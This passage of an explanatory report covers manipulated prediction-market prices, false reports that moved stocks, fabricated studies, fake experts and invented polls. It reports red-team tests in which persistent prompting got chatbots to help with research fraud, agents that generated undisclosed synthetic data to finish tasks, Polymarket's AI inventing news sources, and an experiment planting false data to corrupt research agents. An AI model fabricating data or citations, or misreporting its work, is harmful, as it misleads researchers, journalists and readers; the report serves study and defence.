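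The best-documented case of a pushed market price is from 2004. At 2:30 p.m. on October 15, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election stood at 54 on TradeSports, an online exchange based in Dublin. Within a few minutes, a single investor's sales drove it down to 10. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its old level. A smaller attack in September lowered the price by 13 points, and it took about 45 minutes to recover.

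The trader used about $20,000 in the October attack, and Rhode and Strumpf calculate that buying the contracts back right away would have lost a little over a tenth of that. The attack received wide press coverage, while a full-page advertisement in The Wall Street Journal would have cost $200,000. They conclude that if the aim was publicity, the attack succeeded. That seems too generous, because much of the coverage was about the attack itself, after TradeSports confirmed that one investor was responsible, and a story about somebody dumping Bush contracts doesn't make Bush look likely to lose.

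Rhode and Strumpf also tried to manipulate prices themselves. In 2000 they made a series of random investments in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university-run exchange. These trades made up about 2% of all trading in its presidential markets. Prices typically returned to their previous levels within a few hours.

Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, obtained every transaction in the 2012 presidential market on Intrade, another exchange in Ireland, with the names removed. One trader's account had placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney in the final two weeks. On the afternoon of Election Day there were standing orders to buy more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28% to 30% and to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70% to 71%. Rothschild and Sethi traced most of these orders to the same trader. As results came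 in, Obama's price rose on Betfair, a larger British exchange. It hardly moved on Intrade for hours, because buyers had to take everything the trader was selling before the price could go above 71%.

The trader spent over $375,000 between 7:30 and 9 p.m. At 9, just as voting ended in Colorado, the last swing state to close its polls, the orders disappeared and Obama's price jumped to Betfair's level. The trader had let other people accept most of the orders and paid for the resulting trades, so this wasn't spoofing. The account lost close to $7 million over the campaign.

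Rothschild and Sethi can't prove a motive. The trader might have thought Romney was underpriced, but Romney contracts were consistently cheaper on Betfair, so someone who believed that should have bought them there, unless the practical obstacles for Americans were too great. It also seems unlikely that the trader was betting on a fall in stocks and wanted protection in case a Romney win sent them up, because stocks weren't moving with the candidates' chances in that way. The remaining motive is political. Supporters who think a race is lost may stop donating or stay home, and $7 million is little next to the $2.6 billion that Americans spent on that presidential campaign. Rothschild and Sethi doubt that the trading worked, because people could see Betfair's prices and were discussing the discrepancy online at the time.

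In all of these cases, researchers had to guess what the price would have been without the attack, or had only a few attacks to study. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, solved both problems with a large randomized experiment on Manifold, a site where people trade in its own currency. In each of 817 markets, they randomly pushed the price up by 5 points, pushed it down by 5 points, or left it alone. This opened a 10-point gap between the average prices of the markets pushed up and those pushed down. If other traders corrected the pushes, the gap should have closed.

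| Time after the push | Remaining gap |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points |
| 7 days | 7.5 points |
| 30 days | 6.9 points |
| 60 days | 5.6 points |

More than half of the distortion remained after two months. Rasooly and Rozzi attribute this to traders learning from the price. Someone who thought an event had a 50% chance and sees it trading at 55% may decide that other people know something, and raise their own estimate instead of betting against the price. The distortion faded faster in markets with more traders, and in those whose question also appeared on Metaculus, a forecasting site where people could look up another estimate.

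This is good evidence about small markets but weak evidence about large ones. The markets had 27 traders on average, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out any that would have cost more than 200 units of Manifold's currency to move (about $2 at its exchange rate for charitable donations). With so little money at stake, few people will go to much trouble to correct a price. A second experiment, with a currency that users could exchange for dollars, gave broadly similar results.

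The findings conflict less than they seem to. A drop from 54 to 10 without any news is obviously wrong, and in a national election many traders are ready to profit by correcting it. A move from 50 to 55 in a market with 27 traders is believable and hardly worth correcting. Small pushes in quiet markets are therefore the most likely to last, but going by Ibrahim and Zaki's figures, journalists seldom quote those markets. Markets on local elections may be the exception in the last weeks of a campaign, because they have little trading and journalists have few other numbers to quote.

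### The Trump bets of 2024

In the final weeks before the 2024 election, Polymarket gave Donald Trump better odds than forecasters and other exchanges did. The company confirmed that one French trader was behind several accounts that had bet tens of millions of dollars on Trump. Some news reports suggested that somebody was inflating the price to raise Republican morale or to create an excuse for disputing a loss. The trader told The Wall Street Journal that he had no political agenda and only wanted to make money, and Polymarket said it had found no evidence of manipulation.

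Most of the experts CoinDesk interviewed just before the election agreed with Polymarket. Flip Pidot, who runs a business dealing in political contracts, argued that the trader seemed to be trying not to move the price, because he had divided his orders among several accounts and set a maximum price. A manipulator, Pidot said, would "just keep plowing money in blindly". His argument is reasonable for a trader who wants a quick jump but less convincing for one who wants to hold a price steady, since the 2012 Intrade trader also used orders with fixed prices.

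According to CoinDesk's figures from the order book, raising Kamala Harris's price by a point would have taken around $70,000, and raising Trump's around $718,000. Someone who only wanted to create a misleading number could therefore have done it for about a tenth of the money by buying Harris. But $718,000 was a small part of what the French trader had bet, so his purchases could well have raised Trump's odds whatever he intended.

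Trump won, and the bets paid off. A win is compatible with either a 50% or a 60% chance, so the result doesn't settle which was the better estimate. It does make an honest opinion about the race look like enough to explain the bets. Readers who saw the 60% price had no way of knowing how many people were behind it, or how much of it came from one man in France.

### False reports that moved stock prices

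False reports have briefly moved even stock markets, which are far deeper than any election market. On April 23, 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US stocks fell by nearly 1% in about two minutes, which cut the value of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, by around $136 billion. Prices recovered within minutes, once AP staff said the account had been hacked. AI had no known part in writing the message, but trading programs that scan headlines for words such as "explosion" probably made the fall faster.

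On May 22, 2023, accounts on Twitter shared a picture of black smoke beside what was supposed to be the Pentagon. One of the accounts had a paid verification mark and a name that suggested a link to Bloomberg. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3% and recovered within minutes, after the local fire department said there had been no explosion. The picture was probably AI-generated. Experts pointed to a fence that blended into the crowd barriers and a building that didn't match the real one, but nobody has publicly identified who made the picture or with what program.

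The largest of the three swings came from a misreported interview rather than a forgery. On the morning of April 7, 2025, stocks were falling steeply because of President Trump's new tariffs. A television interviewer asked the White House adviser Kevin Hassett whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause, and Hassett answered that the president would decide what he would decide. Accounts on X turned this into a headline that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. CNBC put it on screen, and Reuters repeated it. The S&P 500, down more than 4% earlier in the morning, climbed to a gain of more than 3%, and companies' combined value rose by roughly $2.4 trillion in about ten minutes. The White House called the report fake news, and most of the gain was gone within half an hour. Trump did announce a 90-day pause for most countries two days later, but the report was false when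 it spread. There is no evidence that AI produced the headline.

Three cases can't establish much, but the only one that probably involved AI had the smallest effect. The other two both had a trusted news organization's name attached. The 2025 claim was also one that many investors were hoping to hear, and it concerned what was driving prices that week.

### What manipulation law covers

*Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct* (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the United States, contracts traded on a registered exchange such as Kalshi fall under the Commodity Exchange Act and the rules of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures markets. The act bans spoofing and wash trading by name. It also bans manipulating a price, using deception in connection with a contract, and knowingly spreading false reports that tend to affect the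 price of a commodity. Securities law has similar bans for stocks.

A trader doesn't have to make a profit to break the ban on price manipulation. Under the traditional test, regulators must show that the trader was able to influence the price, that the price was artificial, and that the trader caused this and intended to. This would in principle cover someone who bought contracts at a loss to make a candidate look strong, but intent and artificiality are hard to prove about an election. Regulators can compare the price of wheat with the supply, but there is no agreed correct price for a contract on a mayor's re-election, and the trader can always claim to have thought the candidate would win.

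When the CFTC was trying to stop Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress in 2024, it itself argued that traders could use them to create a false impression of a candidate's chances and so affect fundraising, morale and turnout. Breen recounts that a federal appeals court found too little concrete evidence of such effects to keep the contracts off the market while the case went on. The judges added that they might decide differently if, for example, campaigns were encouraging supporters to buy contracts. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025.

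By 2026 the CFTC was supporting the industry but promising to police it. In June its chairman, Mike Selig, said on CNBC that the agency would "consider a manipulation action" against anyone who artificially drove up the price of an event contract. He was answering a question about someone who urges followers on X to back one side of a contract and then trades the other. He didn't say exactly where promotion becomes manipulation. He spoke days after a jury convicted the investor Andrew Left of using public commentary to move stock prices for his own profit.

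In September the CFTC warned exchanges about contracts on whether a person will say certain words, meet someone or attend an event, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*. That person can decide the outcome, and so can anyone who controls the script. Most of the cases the exchanges themselves have caught this year were of this kind or involved inside information. They include former congressman George Santos, who bet that he wouldn't attend the State of the Union address, and a soldier who bet on the operation to capture Venezuela's president.

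In November the CFTC told Kalshi that it was likely to face charges. Wilkins (2026) reports in *The US Government Just Issued a Stark Warning to Kalshi* that the investigation concerns dozens of products, including weather contracts, that the company allegedly began offering without notifying the agency. Kalshi calls it a procedural error over a handful of contracts. Nobody has suggested that the case involves a manipulated price.

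## Fabricated statistics and studies

Most statistics in the news are never tested by a later event, the way an election tests a poll or an outcome settles a prediction-market contract. When a paper reported in late 2024 that an AI tool had helped scientists discover 44% more new materials, no official count would confirm or contradict it. A false figure of this kind can last until somebody asks where the data came from.

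### An experiment that apparently never happened

The 44% came from a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT. It described an experiment at a large, unnamed American company that had given an AI tool to some of its 1,018 materials scientists before others. The tool suggested recipes for new compounds, and the scientists chose which ones to test. Those with the tool supposedly discovered more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more product prototypes, with the largest gains going to scientists who were already the most successful.

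Futurism's *More than just embarrassing* recounts that The Wall Street Journal, Nature and The Atlantic covered the findings. The Journal photographed Toner-Rodgers between two of MIT's best-known economists, David Autor and the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who called the work "fantastic".

On January 5, 2025, a week after that article, the computer scientist Charles Elkan emailed Autor and Acemoglu with doubts about the paper. According to *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, the Journal's later account by Dugan and Lahart, Elkan couldn't see why a company with such a valuable tool would keep quiet about it. He knew of only two American materials companies with that many scientists, Corning and 3M. Both told the Journal that they hadn't run the experiment or given Toner-Rodgers any data. In late January, Corning filed a complaint over the web address corningresearch.com,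 which Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered. Whoever controlled that address could have sent emails that seemed to come from the company.

The two economists took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February. On May 16 the university announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be withdrawn and said the author was no longer at MIT. Privacy rules prevent MIT from publishing what its review found.

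The study was more likely invented than based on real data, given the companies' denials and the changes between drafts. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real, but that the company wanted to pull out and he faked the agreement that allowed him to use its data. If so, the 44% could still be a genuine measurement. But an April 2024 draft put the 1,018 scientists in 421 teams, or two to three people per team, and a September draft put them in 221 teams, or nearly five per team. The share of ideas that came from AI also fell, from over three-quarters to 57%. A mistake in processing real data could explain one such change, but is less likely to explain both.

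The materials scientist Ben Shindel argued on the day of MIT's announcement that readers could have spotted the problem earlier. In The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, he pointed out that every result was clear and statistically significant, while real experiments on people at work usually produce some muddled ones. Even a round of layoffs fell mainly on the scientists with the worst judgment, as the paper's argument required. One chart, of how closely the new materials resembled existing ones, looked "eerily similar" to a chart in a paper about drugs, and Shindel couldn't see why metals and polymers would follow the same pattern. Noticing this last sign took some knowledge of materials science, and most of the paper's readers were economists or journalists.

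The paper was about AI, but nobody has shown that AI produced its data. An economics student could have generated them with ordinary statistical software.

### The citation loop

In a citation loop, a figure gains credibility because outlets cite one another, without any of them citing an original measurement. This happened with the Median poll, which the Los Angeles mayor's campaign trusted because news outlets had reported it.

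Repetition confirms a figure only if the outlets repeating it have checked it separately. Suppose each outlet that checks a false figure has an even chance of catching it. If five outlets check it independently, the chance that all five miss the problem is 1 in 32. If one checks it and the other four copy that outlet, readers still see five articles, but the chance that the problem was missed is 1 in 2.

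The Toner-Rodgers paper spread slightly differently, because official bodies cited the paper itself and not just press coverage of it. That didn't help them, since nobody outside had seen the data. In March 2025 the US Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025) summarized the paper alongside two other studies, and stated as fact that scientists with early access to the tool "discovered 44% more new materials". Five days later Lagarde (2025), in *The transformative power of AI*, a speech as president of the European Central Bank, cited the paper as evidence that AI helps high performers most. MIT had been reviewing the paper confidentially since early February, so neither the research service nor Lagarde could have known.

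The damage depended on what other evidence Lagarde and the congressional summary had. Lagarde also cited studies of business owners and investors, so she lost one of three pieces of evidence for her point. The congressional summary was worse off because its other two studies, of programmers and customer-service workers, found that the less experienced gained most, and only the Toner-Rodgers paper reported the opposite.

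The Congressional Research Service removed the paper from its report on the day of MIT's announcement and added a note quoting the university. This was an excellent correction, but the revised version still says that the findings show "how much is still unknown" about which workers AI will affect most. In the original, that remark followed from the disagreement between the studies, but the two that remain agree with each other.

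### Datasets made with AI

A year before the Toner-Rodgers paper appeared, a group led by the Italian eye surgeon Giuseppe Giannaccare showed that a language model could invent research data on request. According to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024), the group used GPT-4 with a statistical analysis tool to invent data for a trial of two corneal transplant operations for keratoconus, a disease that deforms the cornea. The fake dataset covered 160 men and 140 women, and in it one operation clearly worked better. A real trial of 77 people in 2010 had found that both operations gave similar results for up to two years.

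Two biostatisticians who examined the file for Nature found patients whose names didn't match their sex, too many ages ending in 7 or 8, and no relationship between each patient's eye tests before and after surgery. They needed a thorough examination to find these flaws, and few reporters who receive a study would ask for its data.

A blog post by Wjst, *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn't recognized by forensic experts?*, called Nature's report on the demonstration largely misleading and argued that credible trial data were much harder to make. Wjst then joined members of the original group on a follow-up study (Taloni, Coco and seven colleagues, 2025). They asked the newer GPT-4o for 12 datasets and ran 304 statistical checks, which found 103 signs of fabrication. They then wrote detailed instructions for a customized version of the model and had it make 12 more. The same number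 of checks found 14 signs, and four of these datasets passed as authentic.

Fourteen failed checks is low, since a set of genuine files would fail about 15 if each check wrongly flagged honest data one time in twenty, a common threshold in statistics. But the people who wrote the instructions also ran the checks, so they knew which signs of forgery to remove. An examiner with different checks might have caught the four that passed. Both sides of the earlier argument have a point, because a quick request to a chatbot produced poor forgeries, while experts who put in some work got better ones. Current models are much better at statistics than GPT-4o, so a good forgery probably takes less work now.

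Companies try to train their models to refuse such requests, with mixed success. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper*, a reprint of a Nature article from March 2026, describes a test of 13 models on requests ranging from naive curiosity to outright fraud. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked once. When the simulated user kept the conversation going with replies such as "can you tell me more", every model eventually helped with something. Grok-4 resisted some requests at first, but in one case wrote a machine-learning paper with made-up results.

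The test defined "help" broadly, to include giving information that might be useful to a fraudster. Anthropic's models resisted best, but that result calls for some caution because one of the two people behind the test works there (he took part in a personal capacity) and Anthropic's software designed and ran most of it. Anthropic separately measured how often models wrote something a person could use for fraud. Its Claude Opus 4.6 did so about 1% of the time, and Grok-3 more than 30%.

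A model can also invent data when nobody has asked it to. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) describes 33 research tasks that an AI agent can finish only through misconduct. When the instructions stopped pressing agents to complete the task, they less often fabricated data without disclosing it, but they still generated synthetic data. A researcher who trusts such an agent could unknowingly publish invented results.

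It isn't known how much of this reaches print. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), which proposes a way to detect AI-fabricated tables in papers, says a lack of data makes it hard to tell how common such tables are.

### Surveys and experts from publicists

Far more of the "research" in newspapers comes from companies and campaigns that want publicity. In *Research that aids publicists but not the public*, the economist John Kay recalls hearing on the news that 95% of British children had been victims of crime. The figure was probably true in a sense, because pushing a classmate is legally a crime. The people who produced it chose a definition that almost everyone would meet, and they said openly that they wanted to draw attention to child abuse.

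Other publicists make claims without measuring anything. RNZ (2023), New Zealand's public radio broadcaster, criticized the news site 1News for a story headlined "Research reveals what remote workers could look like in the future". The story featured "Anna", a computer-generated woman apparently invented by a Scottish furniture company, whose claw hands and hunched back were meant to show what working from home could do to people by 2100.

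The British trade publication Press Gazette has tried to trace the people behind such stories and often failed to find them. *Named* (Waugh, 2026) lists more than 50 apparently fake experts who had featured over 1,000 times in newspapers, magazines and online titles. A supposed psychiatrist who worked for a sex-toy website appeared dozens of times. The usual motive is to get a link from a newspaper's website, which raises a company's own site in search results.

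Waugh and Ponsford (2026), in *Faces of fakery*, tried to measure the problem by checking 250 articles that quoted experts, 50 from each of five British newspapers. They found 24 experts who didn't exist, couldn't be traced or weren't named. That rate, about one per ten articles, doesn't apply to the whole British press, because Press Gazette chose newspapers that it had already caught publishing such material. Some of the untraceable experts may be real people who avoid the internet. But in at least one case, a travel company admitted that its much-quoted writer Jessie Chambers wasn't a real person and described her as a "representative voice" for its staff.

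These investigations document invented people much better than invented numbers. Three linked agencies sent journalists hundreds of emails. *Dubious PR agencies are bombarding journalists with fake content* (Waugh, 2025) quotes one subject line that urged drivers to remove a common add-on that "increases fuel use by 39%". Two of the people quoted in the agencies' releases, a former police officer and a chef, were extremely hard to find online. Press Gazette didn't establish where the 39% came from, and it could have come from a real road test. To find out, a reporter would have had to ask the agencies, which often didn't answer follow-up emails.

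AI seems mainly to have increased the number of fabrications. Publicists invented experts and surveys long before 2022, but each one took time to write. Jelena Skene, who runs a service that connects journalists with sources, told Waugh that she noticed little use of AI until about the second quarter of 2025. The service later rejected 25 of 37 applicants in a single surge because it doubted they were authentic. Press Gazette identified AI-written text partly with detection software, which Waugh acknowledges makes mistakes, but the journalists' complaints don't depend on it. The Sun's head of travel said she had given up checking unknown agencies because she didn't have time.

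### Figures credited to someone else

A forger can make invented numbers look credible by attributing them to an established news outlet. Before the 2023 state election in Telangana, in southern India, a "poll of polls" bearing a news channel's name circulated online. It showed the Congress party far ahead of the governing BRS. A Congress spokesperson, Supriya Shrinate, shared the numbers and wrote that they confirmed "what we are seeing on the ground". DT Next's *Opinion poll showing Cong win in Telangana is fake* reports that the fact-checking site AltNews investigated the poll and that the channel denied having carried any opinion polls for the election. Congress later won, but that doesn't make the figures genuine.

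An average of other people's polls is easy to fake because nobody expects it to come with its own questionnaire or sample. Using a real channel's name also meant that the forger didn't have to answer questions, as Wedgewood had to. But the supposed source can deny the figures, so one call to the channel would have exposed the Telangana fake.

A state-linked network can benefit when an AI summary attributes its false claim to a trusted news outlet. On May 23, 2026, the Financial Times reported that the United States and Iran were "edging closer" to an agreement, and that President Trump put the odds at 50/50. On Polymarket, where people were betting on the outcome, an automatically written news summary told users that the Financial Times had reported a deal. CJR's *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026), a Tow Center investigation, traced the summary's link to Pravda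 Trump, a site in a well-documented pro-Russian influence network. The site had presented the 50/50 chance as a completed deal.

The Tow Center counted over a thousand citations of this network across Polymarket. In dozens of them, the link appeared under the name of another outlet, such as Reuters or The Wall Street Journal. The distortion appears to have come from the Russian side and the false labels from Polymarket's software. The network may have wanted its claims to appear under more reputable names, but the investigation doesn't show that it did anything to cause this.

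### What models invent, and what people plant for them

The summary about Iran came from a timeline of AI-written entries explaining why a market's price moved, a feature Polymarket labels experimental. The Tow Center downloaded the timelines of 152 markets with at least $1 million at stake, which held more than 65,000 entries. It sent the Associated Press 353 links that supposedly led to AP articles, and the agency confirmed that none did. The links lacked the item number that real AP addresses contain.

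According to one entry, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a run for president in 2028. According to another, six weeks later, a fundraising shortfall had made her price fall by 40 percent. Ocasio-Cortez has never announced a presidential run, and both entries linked to AP pages that don't exist. The price movements on these timelines come from real trades, so a reader who checks an entry against the price chart would find that part correct, which may well make the entry more convincing than one with an invented number.

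Dividing 353 by 65,000 does not show that the timelines are 99.5% accurate, because the Tow Center sent only links presented as AP stories and also found summaries of real articles that were false or credited to the wrong outlet. The errors were concentrated in election markets. One possible reason is that prices on a distant election keep moving even when little news explains them, and the software writes an explanation anyway.

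Such a system searches the web, picks some pages, writes a summary and attaches a source. It may pick a bad page, as with Iran, misread a good one, or invent a plausible claim and a web address to go with it. Polymarket gets search results from the company Linkup, but it is unclear whether Polymarket displays them directly or uses them to write the summaries, so in most cases outsiders can't tell which step failed.

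Other AI products make similar mistakes. In October 2025, EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) announced the results of a study led by the BBC with 22 public broadcasters, which found that AI assistants misrepresented news 45% of the time. Newer models may do better. Journalists who use these tools can pass the mistakes on under their own names. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) describes a European journalist who apologized for publishing quotes that AI had fabricated. An invented percentage could reach print in the same way, and there would be no misquoted person to object.

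A figure that a model makes up becomes a manufactured number once someone presents it as a measurement. This can happen without anyone trying to deceive, so it isn't manipulation. The chatbots that repeated Wedgewood's polls weren't manipulating anyone either, but they were part of a citation loop.

In seeding, someone plants a false figure where AI systems will find it and repeat it. *Distributed Denial of Science* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) tested a version of this with research agents, which search for data and analyze it with little supervision. The researchers planted false data on five subjects, including hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and ran agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 450 times under contained conditions. The false data corrupted the work in about 223 runs, or half, and the agents detected the problem in only 27. In a real attack, an honest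 scientist who had never heard of the forger would publish the result.

The experiment shows that seeding can work on agents that search for data. It doesn't show that anyone is doing it, or that it would work as well on an ordinary chatbot that weighs one planted page against many others. A subject with few other sources would be the easiest target. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found a partial remedy, which was to make agents audit a dataset before using it, for example by looking for papers that refer to it and for related data to compare it with.

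A planted figure and a model's own mistake can look identical in a news report, but comparing several false figures can help distinguish them. Polymarket's timelines had Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, losing a re-election bid in July 2025 and winning it in September. They also had Kamala Harris sinking to a historic low in the polls and recovering a few months later. Someone trying to help or hurt these politicians probably wouldn't have planted both halves of each story, so the contradictions suggest carelessness. False figures that all favored the same side would be a better reason to suspect that someone planted them.

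## How false numbers spread and what they change

Most of the journalists and campaign staff who passed on the Median and Wedgewood polls believed them. They repeated the figures for the same reasons they repeat genuine polls, so research on ordinary poll coverage helps explain how the invented ones spread. The effects of the invented polls are much harder to establish, because real polls often pointed the same way.

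### Why journalists report polls

In *Transforming Stability into Change*, Larsen and Fazekas (2020) tracked down all 487 voting-intention polls that eight firms conducted in Denmark between the 2011 and 2015 elections, including those that no news outlet had reported. They also collected 4,147 articles about the polls from nine newspapers and two television companies. They measured how much a poll had changed by adding up the sizes of every party's gain or loss since the same firm's previous poll and dividing by two. If one party rises by 3 points while two others fall by 1 and 2, the change is 3 points.

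In 82% of the polls, no party's support had changed by more than chance could explain. The changes in the other 18% may also be mostly noise, because Larsen and Fazekas tested eight parties in each poll, with a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. At that rate, up to a third of polls could show a "significant" change even if no voter had switched.

Journalists still wrote more about the polls that showed more change. A poll with a change of about 5 points got around nine articles, compared with around six for a change of about 2 points. In 58% of articles the headline had a party gaining or losing, and 86% of articles didn't mention statistical uncertainty. Articles about larger changes were less likely to mention uncertainty and more likely to quote politicians reacting to the result. The most covered poll, with 131 articles, put the prime minister's party at a record low of 16.9%.

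The 58% is approximate because a computer model labeled most of these articles, and it agreed with human readers on about 84% of headlines. Larsen and Fazekas chose a country with a fairly neutral press and left out national election campaigns, and they expect the preference for change to be stronger elsewhere. In a later book, they argue that politicians, experts and the public share this preference.

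This preference helps anyone who invents polls, because they can make up a surprising result instead of waiting for one, as an honest pollster must. But a result that is too surprising may lead people to question it.

Polls are also easy to report, since a reporter can turn a release into an article without interviewing anyone. Bridge Michigan's column on the Kid Rock poll, *Kid Rock may be more popular than Stabenow*, called polls at their worst "clickbait, grabbing cheap headlines". Traugott points out that news organizations like to cover an election as a race, and each new poll lets them report who is ahead now. Large national newspapers often have a polling expert who can look at a release before the paper reports it. Local outlets usually don't have one, and local television stations are the least likely to.

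Those local outlets also have fewer good polls to choose from. Peoples and colleagues explain that many polls of primaries come from campaigns or from outside groups with a stake in the result, which can leave few or no independent ones. Good polls cost too much for many of the institutions that used to run them. *Why polling chaos could create big problems for American politics* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes Scott Huffmon, who directs a long-running university poll in South Carolina. He says the poll stopped having people interview voters by phone because "we just can't afford it". The Democratic pollster John Anzalone complains in the same article that the news media will report any poll with a university's name on it, whatever its methods.

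Social media accounts that collect polls often reach people before any reporter does. Many post a screenshot without a link, so readers who want to know who did the poll have to search for it. Mary Radcliffe of the aggregator FiftyPlusOne told Morris (2026) that these accounts should publish only verified results and link to the source.

### Campaigns and the circular check

Campaigns have long promoted dubious surveys to shape news coverage or encourage donors, according to Campaigns & Elections. In 2022 Doug Mastriano, the Republican candidate for governor of Pennsylvania, shared the poll that a high-school student had invented. He also promoted one that supposedly showed him 3.8 points ahead (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Doug Mastriano embraces another dodgy poll showing him with a lead*, 2022). He lost by about 15 points. The Times report describes several Democratic campaigns using unreliable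 polls in 2026 to win over donors and scare off rivals. Lis Smith, a Democratic strategist, predicts that every presidential candidate in 2028 "will have their own cooked poll factory".

A campaign can mislead people without falsifying any numbers, by publishing only its best results. Suppose a race is tied and a campaign pays for five honest polls of 500 people each. By chance alone, the lead in each poll will typically be off by about 4.5 points. The best of the five will on average show the campaign's candidate about 5 points ahead.

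Two days after the Wisconsin primary, a public relations agency with Republican roots released a poll that had the Democratic nominee, David Crowley, ahead by only 4 points. In *Fake Polls, Real Polls Muddle Wisconsin Governor's Race*, Murphy (2026) says he thinks the aim was to calm Republican donors, and asks whether the agency would have published an 8-point lead. That is a fair question, but nobody has shown that the agency held back any results.

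People who promote a poll don't always support the candidate it shows ahead. The conservative MacIver Institute promoted Wedgewood's Wisconsin poll, which was good news for Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist. Murphy notes that Republicans were looking forward to running against a socialist. The poll's supposed sponsor was the "Isthmus Political Report", whose name resembles that of a local newspaper, Isthmus, but the newspaper's editor said the paper had nothing to do with the poll.

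In Los Angeles, Karen Bass's campaign defended its use of Median's poll by pointing to the press coverage. Its spokesman mentioned "multiple news outlets" to LAist but "a news outlet" in TheWrap's *Mayor Bass Falls for Fake Poll Showing Double-Digit Lead Over Nithya Raman*. If each outlet took its figures from Median's release, the number of outlets hardly matters, because the campaign had only compared Median's memo with copies of it.

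The campaign gave this explanation after the Los Angeles Times had exposed the poll. The explanation also helped shift blame to the press, so it may not be the whole reason. The flattering result may have been enough on its own. Jonathan Underland, a strategist on another California campaign, told LAist that he understood the excitement but that a fake poll gives an opponent something to attack. Raman's office did attack the mayor for not vetting the source.

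Mediaite's *Inside the Fake Polling Firm Delivering Fake Data* rightly argues that there was reason to doubt the poll, since Median had no earlier work and had made its first public post on August 9. A political consultant took the opposite view, telling the New York Post that "there would have been no reason for anyone to have doubted" it.

### Candidates and donors

The most serious claim of harm comes from Mallory McMorrow, who was running in Michigan's Democratic primary for the US Senate. On June 24 Wedgewood published a poll with Abdul El-Sayed at 46%, Haley Stevens at 39% and McMorrow at 9%. She was also the only one of the three who lost to the Republican, Mike Rogers, in the poll. She left the race on July 5, a month before the vote.

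After Wedgewood confessed in October, McMorrow wrote that "donations dried up", that her volunteers were devastated, and that reporters "hounded me with calls to drop out". She added that the poll contradicted her campaign's own polling. Raw Story's *Ex-Senate hopeful erupts after pollster admits faking data* (2026) quotes her statement in full.

A bad poll could plausibly help end a campaign, because genuine ones do. Governor Janet Mills of Maine suspended her Senate campaign this spring after low poll numbers left her short of money. Mandela Barnes quit the Wisconsin governor's race two weeks before the primary, saying it was "very clear who our nominee is going to be", a reference to Hong, who lost.

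But Wedgewood was one of several firms that showed McMorrow far behind. A poll that Steve Mitchell conducted for MIRS, a news service covering Michigan politics, had already put her at 6%, with El-Sayed at 42% and Stevens at 33%. Wedgewood's invented figure for her was 9%, three points higher. Donors who saw only the real polls could well have reached the same conclusion.

Mitchell's poll also raised doubts. He had sent it by text message with an open link, and he acknowledged to the Daily Caller News Foundation that bad actors can hijack such links. He also called the method standard practice and said he had safeguards. McMorrow's campaign complained, and MIRS dropped the poll from its coverage, according to The Western Journal's *News Outlet Caves to Democratic Senate Candidate, Kills Poll*.

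This dispute may have made Wedgewood's poll more damaging than its numbers alone would have. A campaign can dismiss one bad poll with a questionable method, but a second one from an apparently unrelated firm is much harder to dismiss. Wedgewood's poll looked like independent confirmation, although nobody had interviewed any voters for it.

McMorrow didn't say how much the donations fell or when. Campaigns have to report dated contributions to the Federal Election Commission, so a researcher could check whether donations fell after June 24 or had already been falling for weeks. A sudden drop would support her account, but other polls or news could also have contributed to it.

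Nobody will find out whether McMorrow's low numbers were right, because she left the race before anyone could vote for her. The last eight genuine public polls of that primary all had El-Sayed ahead of Stevens by double digits, but he won by about 1 point. In a contest that close, McMorrow's departure could have decided who won, depending on which candidate her supporters chose instead. The fake poll may have mattered a great deal if it contributed to her decision to leave, but the available evidence doesn't show that it contributed.

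### Voters

Polls could affect voters in at least two ways. In a bandwagon effect, people move toward the candidate who seems to be winning. Polls can also affect whether people bother to vote. A standard model of voting has a person vote if

P × B + D > C

where P is the chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if the preferred candidate wins, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty, and C is the cost in time and trouble. A number that makes the race look settled lowers P, for supporters of both candidates.

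Sean Westwood, who later built the AI survey agent, ran two experiments on this with Messing and Lelkes (*Projecting Confidence*, 2020). In the first, 4,151 members of Pew's panel read about an imaginary Senate race. Some read the expected vote share of the candidate who shared their views, some read that candidate's chance of winning, and some read both. The two numbers came from the same simulated polls, so an expected 55% of the vote matched an 87% chance of winning.

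People who read that a candidate would get 55% of the vote expected 56.5% on average. Those who read that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning expected a vote share of 64.6%, which would be a landslide. About 9% of the people who saw only a chance of winning seem to have mistaken it for a share of the vote. Around 93% of people said they would vote, whichever number they had seen, but saying so in a survey takes less effort than voting.

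The second experiment therefore made voting cost money. Westwood and colleagues recruited 1,171 people from an online panel, gave each $15, and had them play five rounds of an election between two teams. Voting cost $1. Each player gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost, so voting was worth the $1 only if the vote had more than a 25% chance of deciding the result. Before deciding whether to vote, players saw an expected vote share and a chance of winning, which the researchers had set at random.

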